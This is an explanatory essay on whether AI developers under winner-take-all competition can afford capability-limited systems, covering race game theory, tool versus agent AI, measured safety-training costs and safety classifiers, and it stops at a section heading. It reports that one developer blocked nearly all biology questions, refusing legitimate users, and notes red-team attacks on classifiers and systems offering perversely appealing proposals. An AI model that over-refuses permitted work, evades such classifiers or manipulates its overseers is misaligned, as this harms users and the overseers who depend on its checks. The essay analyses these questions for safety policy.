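# Winner-take-all competition and whether AI developers can afford a capability-limited system

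## The argument that no one can afford a limited system

In a winner-take-all contest, the best performer gets all or nearly all of the prize, however small its margin. In an auction for a single painting, for example, the highest bidder gets the painting even if the bid is only a dollar more than the next. A pessimistic argument about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) holds that nobody in such a contest will give up a significant advantage, so nobody in one will accept an AI system that does less than it could for the sake of safety. If the argument is sound, safety proposals that rely on limiting AI systems would fail even if researchers knew exactly how to build them, because the people under the most pressure would refuse to use such systems.

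Many specialists share the worry behind the argument. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk. "Competitive dynamics", a race in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage, tied for the highest mean severity score. The experts' average estimate of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, was 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as they were. When the experts assumed a set of pragmatic mitigations, however, competitive dynamics was no longer among the risks with a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe.

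In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, postponed the early training of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No law required its competitors to wait too. The company's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, and in its filing to investors it had warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece. On the pessimistic argument, a company in that position cannot afford to hold back, or at least not for long.

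### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Rewards go by rank. The best performer gets all or nearly all of the prize, and a narrow lead is worth about as much as a wide one.
2. A safety limit costs enough performance to change the rank.
3. Some rival will not accept the limit.
4. Each actor would rather bear the risk of an unlimited system than lose.

Therefore no actor in the contest will accept a capability-limited system.

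*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, states premises 2 and 3 in nearly this form. It argues that competitive settings penalise AI systems that cannot act by themselves and that some people will choose the ones that can.

The argument depends on all four premises. Without premise 1, a cautious firm earns somewhat less than its rivals but stays in business. Without premise 2, limiting the system puts a developer at little or no disadvantage. Without premise 3, the developer has no rival to lose to, and without premise 4, it may prefer coming second to accepting the danger. Premises 1 and 2 concern the contest and the technology, and one could in principle check them by measurement. Premise 3 is a forecast of what other people will do, and premise 4 is a claim about what the actors want.

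Amodei accepts something close to premise 3. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Yet he ordered a six-week delay. These positions are consistent if Anthropic can wait that long without losing its place, in which case premise 2 is false for that particular limit. The argument therefore depends a good deal on the kind of limit.

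### What counts as a limit

A capability-limited system is an AI system that, for the sake of safety, is deliberately restricted from doing something it could do or built to be less capable than it could have been. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers the structured arguments developers give for a system's safety, distinguishes two ways to support a claim that a system is limited. In a control argument, the system is capable of serious harm but its developers restrict it, while in an intrinsic argument, the system could not cause serious harm however anyone modified or used it. A rival has less reason to trust that a restriction will last, because a developer can lift it quickly, whereas adding an ability the system never acquired takes time.

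Limits also differ in what they restrict. Under a limit on actions, the system provides information and people do the acting. Such a system is usually called tool AI, while one that acts by itself is called agent AI. A limit on speed lets the system act, but only after a human has approved each step. A limit on optimisation restricts how hard the system searches for the best result. Its developers might have it stop at a plan that is good enough, since the most extreme plans are the most likely to have unforeseen effects.

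Developers also limit what a system will answer and who may use it. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released on 28 September 2026, restricts high-risk requests about cyberattacks and hands some tasks to other models, according to a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*). Developers can limit when they train or release a system too, as Anthropic did in November. OpenAI did the same when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI announced the delay on the day its competitor Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5.

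Premise 2 has to hold for the specific limit and contest in question. A refusal to help with break-ins hardly hurts a model's sales to firms that want office memos written, but it might greatly hurt sales to firms that sell security testing. Requiring a human to approve each step hardly slows a drug company, whose trials last for years, but is ruinous where rivals act in microseconds. The effect of a delay depends on the size of the developer's lead. Amodei described six weeks as substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But a company that leads by three months can spend six weeks on safety and still be in front, while one that leads by a month would fall behind.

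### How steep is the contest?

Premise 1 sounds like a yes-or-no matter. Economists who study contests treat it as a matter of degree, and they often describe it with a contest success function, a formula that turns the contestants' capabilities into shares of the prize. In the common version, associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, an actor's share is its capability raised to a power *r*, divided by the sum of the same terms for all the actors:

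share of actor *i* = *c*ᵢʳ ÷ (*c*₁ʳ + *c*₂ʳ + … + *c*ₙʳ)

The result can be either an actor's share of a divisible prize, such as a market, or its chance of winning an indivisible one, such as a war. The power *r* sets how steeply rewards rise with capability. At *r* = 0, all actors get the same reward regardless of capability, and as *r* grows without bound, the most capable actor takes everything.

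Suppose two firms each have a capability of 100, and one accepts a safety limit that lowers its capability to 95. The cautious firm still gets 48.7% of the prize at *r* = 1, which most boards could accept, but it gets 37.5% at *r* = 10 and 0.6% at *r* = 100. The safety tax, meaning the performance, speed or money that an actor gives up to make its system safer, is five points in each case. For two firms that are nearly level, a safety tax of one per cent reduces the cautious firm's share of the prize by roughly *r*/4 percentage points: a quarter of a point at *r* = 1, two and a half points at *r* = 10, and over twenty at *r* = 100. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore not really independent, because a smaller safety tax is enough to ruin a firm when *r* is higher.

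The pessimistic argument tends to leave out that, under the formula, shares depend only on the ratio between the capabilities. If both firms accept the limit and drop to 95, each still gets half the prize, whether *r* is 1 or 100. Even in a steep contest, where a firm that holds back alone loses heavily, firms that hold back together lose nothing, at least in shares of the prize.

The steepness of the real contests is an empirical question, and at least one market does not look very steep. *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* examines worldwide app-store data for seven consumer AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and concludes that this is not a winner-take-all market. Major product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that the leading products took users directly from one another. This is decent evidence against premise 1 for chatbots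 on phones, but weaker evidence about AI development in general. Fast growth can hide a struggle over market share, because a product can gain users and still fall behind its competitors. The prize that worries the pessimist is also more often a military advantage, or being the first to own a system that can do the research for the next one, than a phone app.

People also use "winner-take-all" to mean "zero-sum", which describes a contest where one side's gain is the other side's loss. Two bakers who divide a fixed number of customers in proportion to the quality of their bread are in a zero-sum contest, but neither gets all the customers. A contest can also be winner-take-all without being zero-sum. For example, the winner's system might cause a disaster that ruins both sides. The distinction matters because in a strictly zero-sum contest between two actors, no pact could make both better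 off, so there would be no point in discussing mutual restraint. The case for a pact rests on what the actors have at stake besides the prize, above all the risk of a disaster that would harm all of them, whoever caused it.

First-mover advantage rewards whoever arrives early, so a latecomer with a better product may still lose. Under increasing returns, users bring revenue and data, which improve the product and attract more users. A small lead then grows into a large one, even if no single round of the competition is winner-take-all. With either effect, a firm that waits six weeks may lose more than six weeks of sales.

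Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, make a similar distinction in different terms. They use "winner-takes-all effects" for lock-in and economies of scale, which can keep a leader in front after its performance advantage has gone. They use "zero-sum competition" for contests in which a slightly better system earns far more, such as algorithmic trading, law and entertainment. A high *r* describes these contests. (They concede that such markets may still grow overall, in which case an economist would not call them zero-sum.) But they also note that many applications have a ceiling beyond which better performance stops being useful. Software that reads handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement brings little benefit. Near such a ceiling, premise 1 fails and smaller firms catch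 up.

### Two firms and one decision

The contest success function shows what an actor loses by holding back. Predicting what each actor will choose requires considering both actors' choices together. In the table below, two firms each decide whether to accept a safety limit. The numbers show how well each firm does overall, with Firm A's result first.

| | Firm B limits | Firm B does not limit |
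|---|---|---|
| Firm A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm A does not limit | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A firm's best reply is the choice that serves it best given what the other firm does. If Firm B limits, Firm A gets 3 by limiting and 5 by not limiting. If Firm B does not limit, Firm A gets 0 by limiting and 1 by not limiting. So Firm A does better without the limit in either case, and Firm B, whose position is the same, reasons likewise. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each actor does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. (To defect is simply to go without the limit.)

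A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this table is the cell where neither firm limits its system. Both firms would like to leave it, but if either limited alone, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0.

Now suppose that an unlimited system that wins has a 60% chance of going badly wrong and leaving its owner with nothing. The payoff of 5 then falls to 2 on average, which changes two cells in the table.

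| | Firm B limits | Firm B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm A does not limit | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The same danger should also reduce the 1s, but the order of the results stays the same as long as they remain above 0, so the table leaves them at 1 for simplicity. If Firm B does not limit its system, Firm A still does better by not limiting, since it gets 1 instead of 0. But if Firm B limits, Firm A now gets 3 by limiting and only 2 by not limiting. The game has become a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each firm's best reply is to do what the other does. Both firms limiting is therefore an equilibrium, and so is neither limiting.

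Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, but it will last only if it also survives small shocks, mistakes and doubts. Let *p* be Firm A's confidence that Firm B will limit. Firm A gets 3*p* on average by limiting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* by defecting, so limiting is better only if *p* is more than one half. A firm that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to defect will therefore defect first, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint. If the payoff for defecting against a rival that limits were 2.9 instead of 2, the firm would need to be about 91% sure of its rival. At exactly 3, mutual restraint would still be a Nash equilibrium because defecting would gain nothing, but any doubt about the rival would make defecting the better choice.

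The literature is divided on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model the actors value relative capability over absolute safety, because defeat by an opponent is an immediate danger and a misaligned AI system is a prospective one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and argues that the trust dilemma is the better model because such a race is so dangerous for the racers themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas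 and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

These works agree on the game theory but differ on one quantity, which is what an actor gets by defecting while its rivals hold back. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the actor discounts the disaster, so the value of defecting stays high and the pact collapses. The pact can hold if the actor counts the disaster in full.

The contest success function can be used to estimate roughly how large the risk of disaster must be to deter a firm from defecting. The two firms again have a capability of 95 under the limit and 100 without it. If both limit, each gets half the prize. A firm that defects alone gets 51.3% at *r* = 1, the flattest of these contests, 62.5% at *r* = 10, and 99.4% at *r* = 100, the steepest. If a disaster would leave the defector with nothing, and it cares only about its average share, defecting stops being worthwhile once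 the risk of disaster passes 2.5% at *r* = 1, 20% at *r* = 10 and just under 50% at *r* = 100. Winner-take-all conditions therefore do threaten mutual restraint, because they greatly increase the gain from defecting, even though they don't reduce what each firm gets when both limit.

These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If the firm counts a disaster as a loss the size of the whole prize, rather than as a failure to win it, a risk of about 25% is enough to deter it at *r* = 100. Having more rivals raises the threshold. If five equal firms all hold back, each gets a fifth of the prize, but in the steepest contest a lone defector takes almost all of it, so the risk would have to be nearly 80% to deter a firm from defecting. The firm also decides based on the risk it believes in, which may be much lower than the true risk.

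### Restraint alone and restraint together

The four premises are true in both the prisoner's dilemma table and the trust dilemma table. A firm that limits alone gets 0, as premises 1 and 2 require. Premise 3 is that the rival does not limit, which puts it in the right-hand column. Premise 4 is the preference for 1 over 0. We therefore cannot infer from the premises which game the actors are playing.

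Premises 1 to 4 support a claim only about unilateral restraint, in which one actor limits its system while its rivals go on. A firm whose rival will not limit does best not to limit either. Showing that mutual restraint fails, where all the actors limit their systems, requires the further claim that an actor does better by defecting even when all the others hold back. In the first table this is the preference for 5 over 3, and premises 1 to 4 do not establish that any actor has it.

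A pessimist might reply that premise 3 settles the matter, because if some rival will not accept the limit, then not all the actors will accept it. That inference is correct, but its significance depends on why the rival refuses. The rival may gain by defecting against others who hold back, in which case the further claim is true and the pessimist's argument depends on it. Or it may be willing to hold back but expect the others to defect. Premise 3 is then true only because everyone believes it, and it would stop being true if they believed something else. Formal race models allow for this sort of spiral. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in one such model, a firm that cuts its safety to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same.

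Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, in effect makes the missing step explicit. He lists five conditions that together produce a coordination failure: several independent actors, choices that harm others, defection that is better for each actor whatever the rest do, an outcome worse for all than cooperation, and obstacles to enforcement. The third condition cannot be derived from the others. Dasdan believes that AI development meets all five. He is right that this needs to be established, but his preliminary working paper, which he says was written with AI assistance, is not enough to establish it.

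A better reply for the pessimist is that the further claim need not be true of everyone. A capable actor who does not believe in the disaster, or does not mind it, faces the payoffs in the first table while the rest face those in the second, and that actor can break the pact alone. The problem gets worse as the number of rivals grows. Suppose that a single defector is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, and that a firm has seven rivals, each with a 90% probability of keeping to the limit. The chance that all seven keep to it is 48%, just below the one half that the second table requires, so the firm should defect even though each rival is quite trustworthy.

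The remedy depends on why firms defect. If they defect only because they doubt each other, evidence that the others are holding back may be enough. If a firm would defect even against rivals it fully trusted, evidence will not help, and someone has to change its incentives. In the first table, a penalty of more than 2 on any firm without a limit would make limiting the best choice whatever the other firm does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, touches on the same difference when he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that he considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants legally enforceable standards for the whole frontier industry.

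Before its delay of November 2026, Anthropic had made a different promise, to slow down if every rival did too. *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". In a trust dilemma the pledge is sensible, since it commits the company to restraint exactly when restraint is its best reply. It is empty only if at least one rival would defect even with all the others holding back.

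## What a safety limit costs in performance

Premise 2 is that a safety limit reduces performance enough to change the ranking. The oldest dispute about it concerns limits on actions. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. Google Maps displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

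*Tools versus agents*, a forum post about the critique, quotes Karnofsky's definitions of the two. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. He thought that programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all modern software, so even a very general AI system could run as a tool. If he is right, the tool's advice is as good as the agent's decision, because the same calculation produces both, and the safety tax consists only of having a person read the advice and act on it.

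In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern makes two arguments against this proposal. The first is that agents act faster and more cheaply than people who follow a tool's advice. The second is that a system that is free to act also learns better, so a tool would not make the same calculations as an agent.

### What human approval costs

The first half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a person accounts for a share *h* of the time that a decision takes and the machine accounts for the rest. If the machine becomes *s* times as fast, then for the whole process

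speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If human approval takes up a fraction *h* of a process's time, the overall speed-up approaches 1/*h* as the machine gets faster. The process can become at most twice as fast if approval takes half the time, and ten times as fast if it takes a tenth. Gwern gives the example of a high-frequency trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay, where a limit of twice the speed would be crippling.

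Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine gets faster. Suppose a job takes the machine 90 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking it. A rival that skips the check finishes in 90 minutes instead of 100, a modest advantage. When both firms' machines become ten times as fast, the careful firm needs 19 minutes and the rival needs 9. The check still takes 10 minutes, but it now more than doubles the time for the job. A firm that can easily stay competitive while requiring human approval of this year's system may not be able to do so with the next one.

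Amdahl's law describes a single chain of steps in which each has to wait for the last. A firm with a thousand separate jobs can hire more reviewers, and approval then adds more expense than delay. Gwern gives no measured price for approval, which must vary a great deal with the job. If a reviewer costs 60 dollars an hour and spends two minutes on each action, approval costs 2 dollars an action, which is trivial for a change to a large contract but far too much for an action worth ten cents. Checking one action in twenty would reduce the average cost to ten cents but leave the other nineteen unchecked.

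Human approval may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007 the human partner's errors, including slips of the mouse, were increasingly deciding games. He adds that people who seldom find mistakes in a system's work lose the ability to find them. A firm whose reviewers have lost that ability loses performance by requiring their approval and gains little safety.

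### Whether agents learn better

The second half of Gwern's argument is that a system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. This half is less familiar and, if correct, more damaging to Karnofsky's position. Suppose researchers have 1,000 patients and want to find the best of ten drugs. A fixed design gives each drug to 100 patients. An adaptive design drops the obvious failures early and gives most of the remaining patients the two or three drugs that are hard to tell apart, so it finds the best one more reliably. Gwern cites gains of 50% or more for the best designs over an even split. He sees the same advantage throughout machine learning, for example in networks that concentrate their computation on the most relevant parts of an input.

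Much of this freedom, however, is compatible with a limit on actions. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine does not affect the outside world. A developer can let a system select its own training examples and still forbid it to send money or run an experiment without permission. Gwern's evidence counts heavily against the strictest kind of tool, which only maps inputs to outputs and makes no choices, but against the looser kind only where learning requires action in the world, as in a laboratory.

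Gwern concludes from both halves of his argument that the use of tool AI is a "highly unstable equilibrium". If everyone used tools, anyone who switched to an agent would gain in both action and intelligence, and the others would have to follow. Strictly, such a situation is not a Nash equilibrium. It could be one if agents were dangerous enough to turn the game into a trust dilemma, but Gwern's comparison of performance cannot show whether they are. He allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but says "the pressure will always be there".

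Developers have largely moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, one participant credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in systems that generate text, but thought Gwern was proving right in the end because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could.

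Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so it performs as well as a tool where action doesn't help and better where it does. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and plans far enough ahead for the benefits of its experiments to outweigh the losses. The proof therefore applies to the best possible agent, and not necessarily to the trained agents that a firm can buy.

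The proof also leaves out accidents. Suppose a tool earns its owner 95 dollars a task and an agent earns 100, but once in 10,000 tasks the agent causes an accident that costs 100,000 dollars. Accidents then cost an average of 10 dollars a task, so the agent is worth only 90 dollars a task, less than the tool. But if strangers bear three quarters of the damage, the owner counts only 2.50 dollars a task and prefers the agent. In that case, the limit would benefit society as a whole but still put its owner at a disadvantage.

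### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputes the idea that competition favours unlimited agents. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a text, designing a component or looking for flaws in a design. Developing new services is itself one of the tasks. A system that spends effort on anything outside its task wastes resources, so developers who compete on efficiency will discard it. This also partly answers Gwern's point about learning, because the development process can have the freedom to experiment without the product having it.

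Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. He grants that competition will push people to let machines guide missiles and trade securities, where speed decides the outcome. In strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options for people to choose from. American nuclear strategy took decades to plan and revise, yet it provides for a very fast response. He expects leaders to keep their authority, because handing it over would bring a growing risk for a small benefit.

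Amdahl's law supports Drexler's argument. If a board takes one day to choose a plan that takes 100 days to carry out, a rival without a board saves only about 1% of the time. The argument is weaker where many fast decisions add up to a strategic one, since the course of a war may be settled before a board can meet again. Drexler also suggests that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and "make a quick, gut choice". That preserves the leader's authority, but it's a poor check on the system that wrote the menu, and Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems whose proposals are perversely appealing.

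Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model anticipates a world in which dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, "and perhaps unavoidably". If his argument succeeds, it refutes premise 2 but not premise 3. Some people may still build unlimited agents, but the others would not have to copy them to stay competitive.

### The safety tax in alignment research

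Researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a field called alignment, have long worried that nobody will use a safe method that costs too much. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other before a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that refuting a lie would prove easier than telling one, and that the resulting systems would be about as strong as systems trained with no safety measures. (The third of them is the Dario Amodei who now runs Anthropic.)

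"AI safety via debate" also considers whether training for debate would weaken a system. Playing the debate game may take up capacity that the system could have used to know the answer, and human judges are slower and more expensive than a simulation. The paper gives three reasons for hope. Direct training often needs auxiliary networks too, so it may be no easier. Looking for objections to one's own argument is a good way to think. And people may not want answers that nobody can explain, in which case they lose little by waiting for a system that can explain them, provided that "the delay is acceptable". That condition is hard to meet in a winner-take-all contest. The paper's one experiment measured how often a judge could identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels, so it did not establish how much performance debate training would sacrifice.

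Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. A proposal can have one without the other. For example, a system that imitates human reasoning might be competitive to train for general decision-making but useless for fine motor control.

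The distinction also applies to the limits developers adopt now. A six-week delay before training affects training competitiveness, while a refusal to answer questions about viruses affects performance competitiveness. In 2018 and 2020 these losses were mostly conjecture, but researchers have since measured some of them.

### What safety training costs

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of the alignment tax, or safety tax, as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that falls from 70 to 68 has a tax of two points, and one that rises from 70 to 71 has a tax of minus one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which makes premise 2 partly true by definition. *EvalSafetyGap*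 (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall.

In the best-known recent measurement, safety training made a model less harmful but worse at reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, further trained s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Before this training, the model solved an average of 63.4% of the problems across three mathematics and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of a new set of 1,000 harmful questions. Training on short, abrupt refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also cut the reasoning score to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary model that s1.1-32B was based on. Training on refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning reduced both figures less, to 30.8% for harmful answers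 and 56.3% for reasoning.

The researchers repeated the test with two other models of the same size. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, then the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | Before safety training | After short refusals | After reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6, 60.4 | 35.4, 0.8 | 51.5, 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6, 50.7 | 40.4, 6.3 | 54.6, 42.1 |
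| LIMO-32B | 49.5, 29.5 | 34.9, 1.2 | 41.4, 30.5 |

With reasoned refusals, the DeepSeek model lost one point in performance and became somewhat safer, while LIMO-32B lost eight points and became no safer. A developer can evidently lose a lot of performance without gaining any safety, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to the safety gained.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but only for the procedure they tested, which they describe as a simplified version of how companies build such models. They added safety training last, as a separate stage, without mixing in reasoning problems to preserve what the model had already learned. The experiment is good evidence that crude safety training can destroy half of a model's reasoning ability, but weak evidence of how much a well-funded developer's model would lose, since the developer would notice the loss before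 release and try something else.

Other methods appear to reduce performance less. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the text a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also observes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and barely reduces capability, which is an example of premise 2 within safety research. *SAVeR²* (2026) aims to avoid the performance loss altogether in reasoning models by choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and giving rewards that a program can check.

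*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, at increasing strengths of alignment. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 54.3 to 61.1 for Llama and from 56.4 to 61.1 for Qwen. Scores on school mathematics problems fell by about two points for Llama and nearly seventeen for Qwen. These changes would be a loss for a company selling homework help, though they might be a gain for one selling reference works.

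All these figures compare a model with an earlier version of itself. In a contest, a developer cares how its finished product compares with a rival's, which has usually had some safety training too. Premise 2 therefore depends on how much more performance the developer loses to safety training than its rival does.

### What safety classifiers cost

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The simplest version, which uses the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raises running costs by about 25%, according to Anthropic. The company's first purpose-built classifiers increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made them hard to deploy.

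The second generation of classifiers needs far less computation. A probe that takes very little computation reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, so the rate of wrongful refusals can be no higher than that. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system, and no single attack drew out answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Anthropic measured its own product, but the trend is clear enough. Within about a year, the extra computation for this kind of limit fell from roughly 25% to roughly 1%.

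The performance loss grew again when Anthropic had a more dangerous model to protect. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, the widely available version of a model that selected partners could use with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, or refused them. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks AI models, found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Fable 5 still ranked first, with a score of 64.9.

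*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects the results of several independent tests. The evaluator Vals AI scored the model twice, once including the weaker model's answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. The score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 22.0% overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher on both measures, with 23.8% and 24.0%, so the classifiers were not the reason Fable 5 ranked below it on that test.

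Besides using computation and causing refusals, the safeguards required more staff. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An improved classifier, added at the end of June, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that customers also paid for the diverted requests.

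Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Hubinger's terms, Anthropic chose to give up performance competitiveness in one field to protect its schedule. By August it had retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Most of that performance loss was therefore temporary, although the company said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research.

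### Limits that customers want

A safety tax can be negative, as the TruthfulQA scores suggest, if the limit makes the product more valuable to buyers. In the example of the agent that causes a 100,000-dollar accident once in 10,000 tasks, a customer liable for the accidents should pay more for the limited version, even though it earns less on an ordinary day. Irving and colleagues' third reason for hope applies to a bank that has to justify its lending decisions to a regulator, since it may have no use for an accurate answer that nobody can explain.

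Medical research is a stronger case because, as Drexler points out, law, ethics and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments on people. An AI system that sets out the likely human consequences of a research proposal saves the hospital work it would have to do anyway. A rival's fully autonomous system has no speed advantage in that market, because the hospital can't lawfully use the extra speed. These are arguments about what customers should want, and a benchmark gain alone doesn't prove that anyone pays for it.

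The argument from reliability also covers only some kinds of harm. Customers have a reason to pay for a system that won't delete their files or invent a legal precedent. They have much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help somebody else build a biological weapon, because the benefit goes to strangers while customers have some of their own legitimate requests refused. Anthropic expected its biology block to frustrate legitimate users and imposed it anyway. A safety limit is most likely to make a system more competitive when it prevents everyday accidents, and less competitive when it guards against the catastrophes that worry the pessimist most.

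### The tax and the gap

A leading developer that accepts a safety limit stays ahead if the performance it loses, minus any its nearest rival loses to limits of its own, is smaller than its lead. In mid-2026 the leads were small. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that, on a version of Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Opus 5 scored 61, Fable 5 scored 60 with its diversions included, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.

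Suppose, as a rough assumption, that such scores can stand in for capability in the contest success function, and that a developer scoring 60 faces one rival scoring 59. In a steep contest, with *r* = 100, the leader gets 84% of the prize. If a safety limit lowers its score by 0.3%, about what Fable 5 lost on the overall Vals index when its refusals counted as failures, its share falls to 80%, still ahead of its rival. If the loss is 11%, as it was for s1.1-32B after the gentler of the two kinds of refusal training, the developer gets practically nothing. Even at *r* = 10, an 11% loss would reduce its share from 54% to about 27%.

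Premise 2 is therefore true for crude safety training almost anywhere that rivals are close, but not for the best recent classifiers on general work. It can also be true for a good classifier in the field it blocks. Fable 5's rank on a general index hardly mattered to a drug company that wanted help with toxicology in August 2026, because Fable 5 passed such questions to Opus 5. A rival only had to beat Opus 5 at toxicology to win that customer.

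## Races in which caution costs speed

A developer can usually choose how much time or performance to give up for safety. It could test a new system for six weeks, for two, or not at all. Game theorists have modelled this choice as a race in which each actor picks its level of safety once. Every precaution slows the actor down, and too few precautions can end in disaster. Because the actors weigh defeat against disaster, the models can also be used to test premise 4, that each actor would rather bear the risk of an unlimited system than lose.

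### How much safety survives

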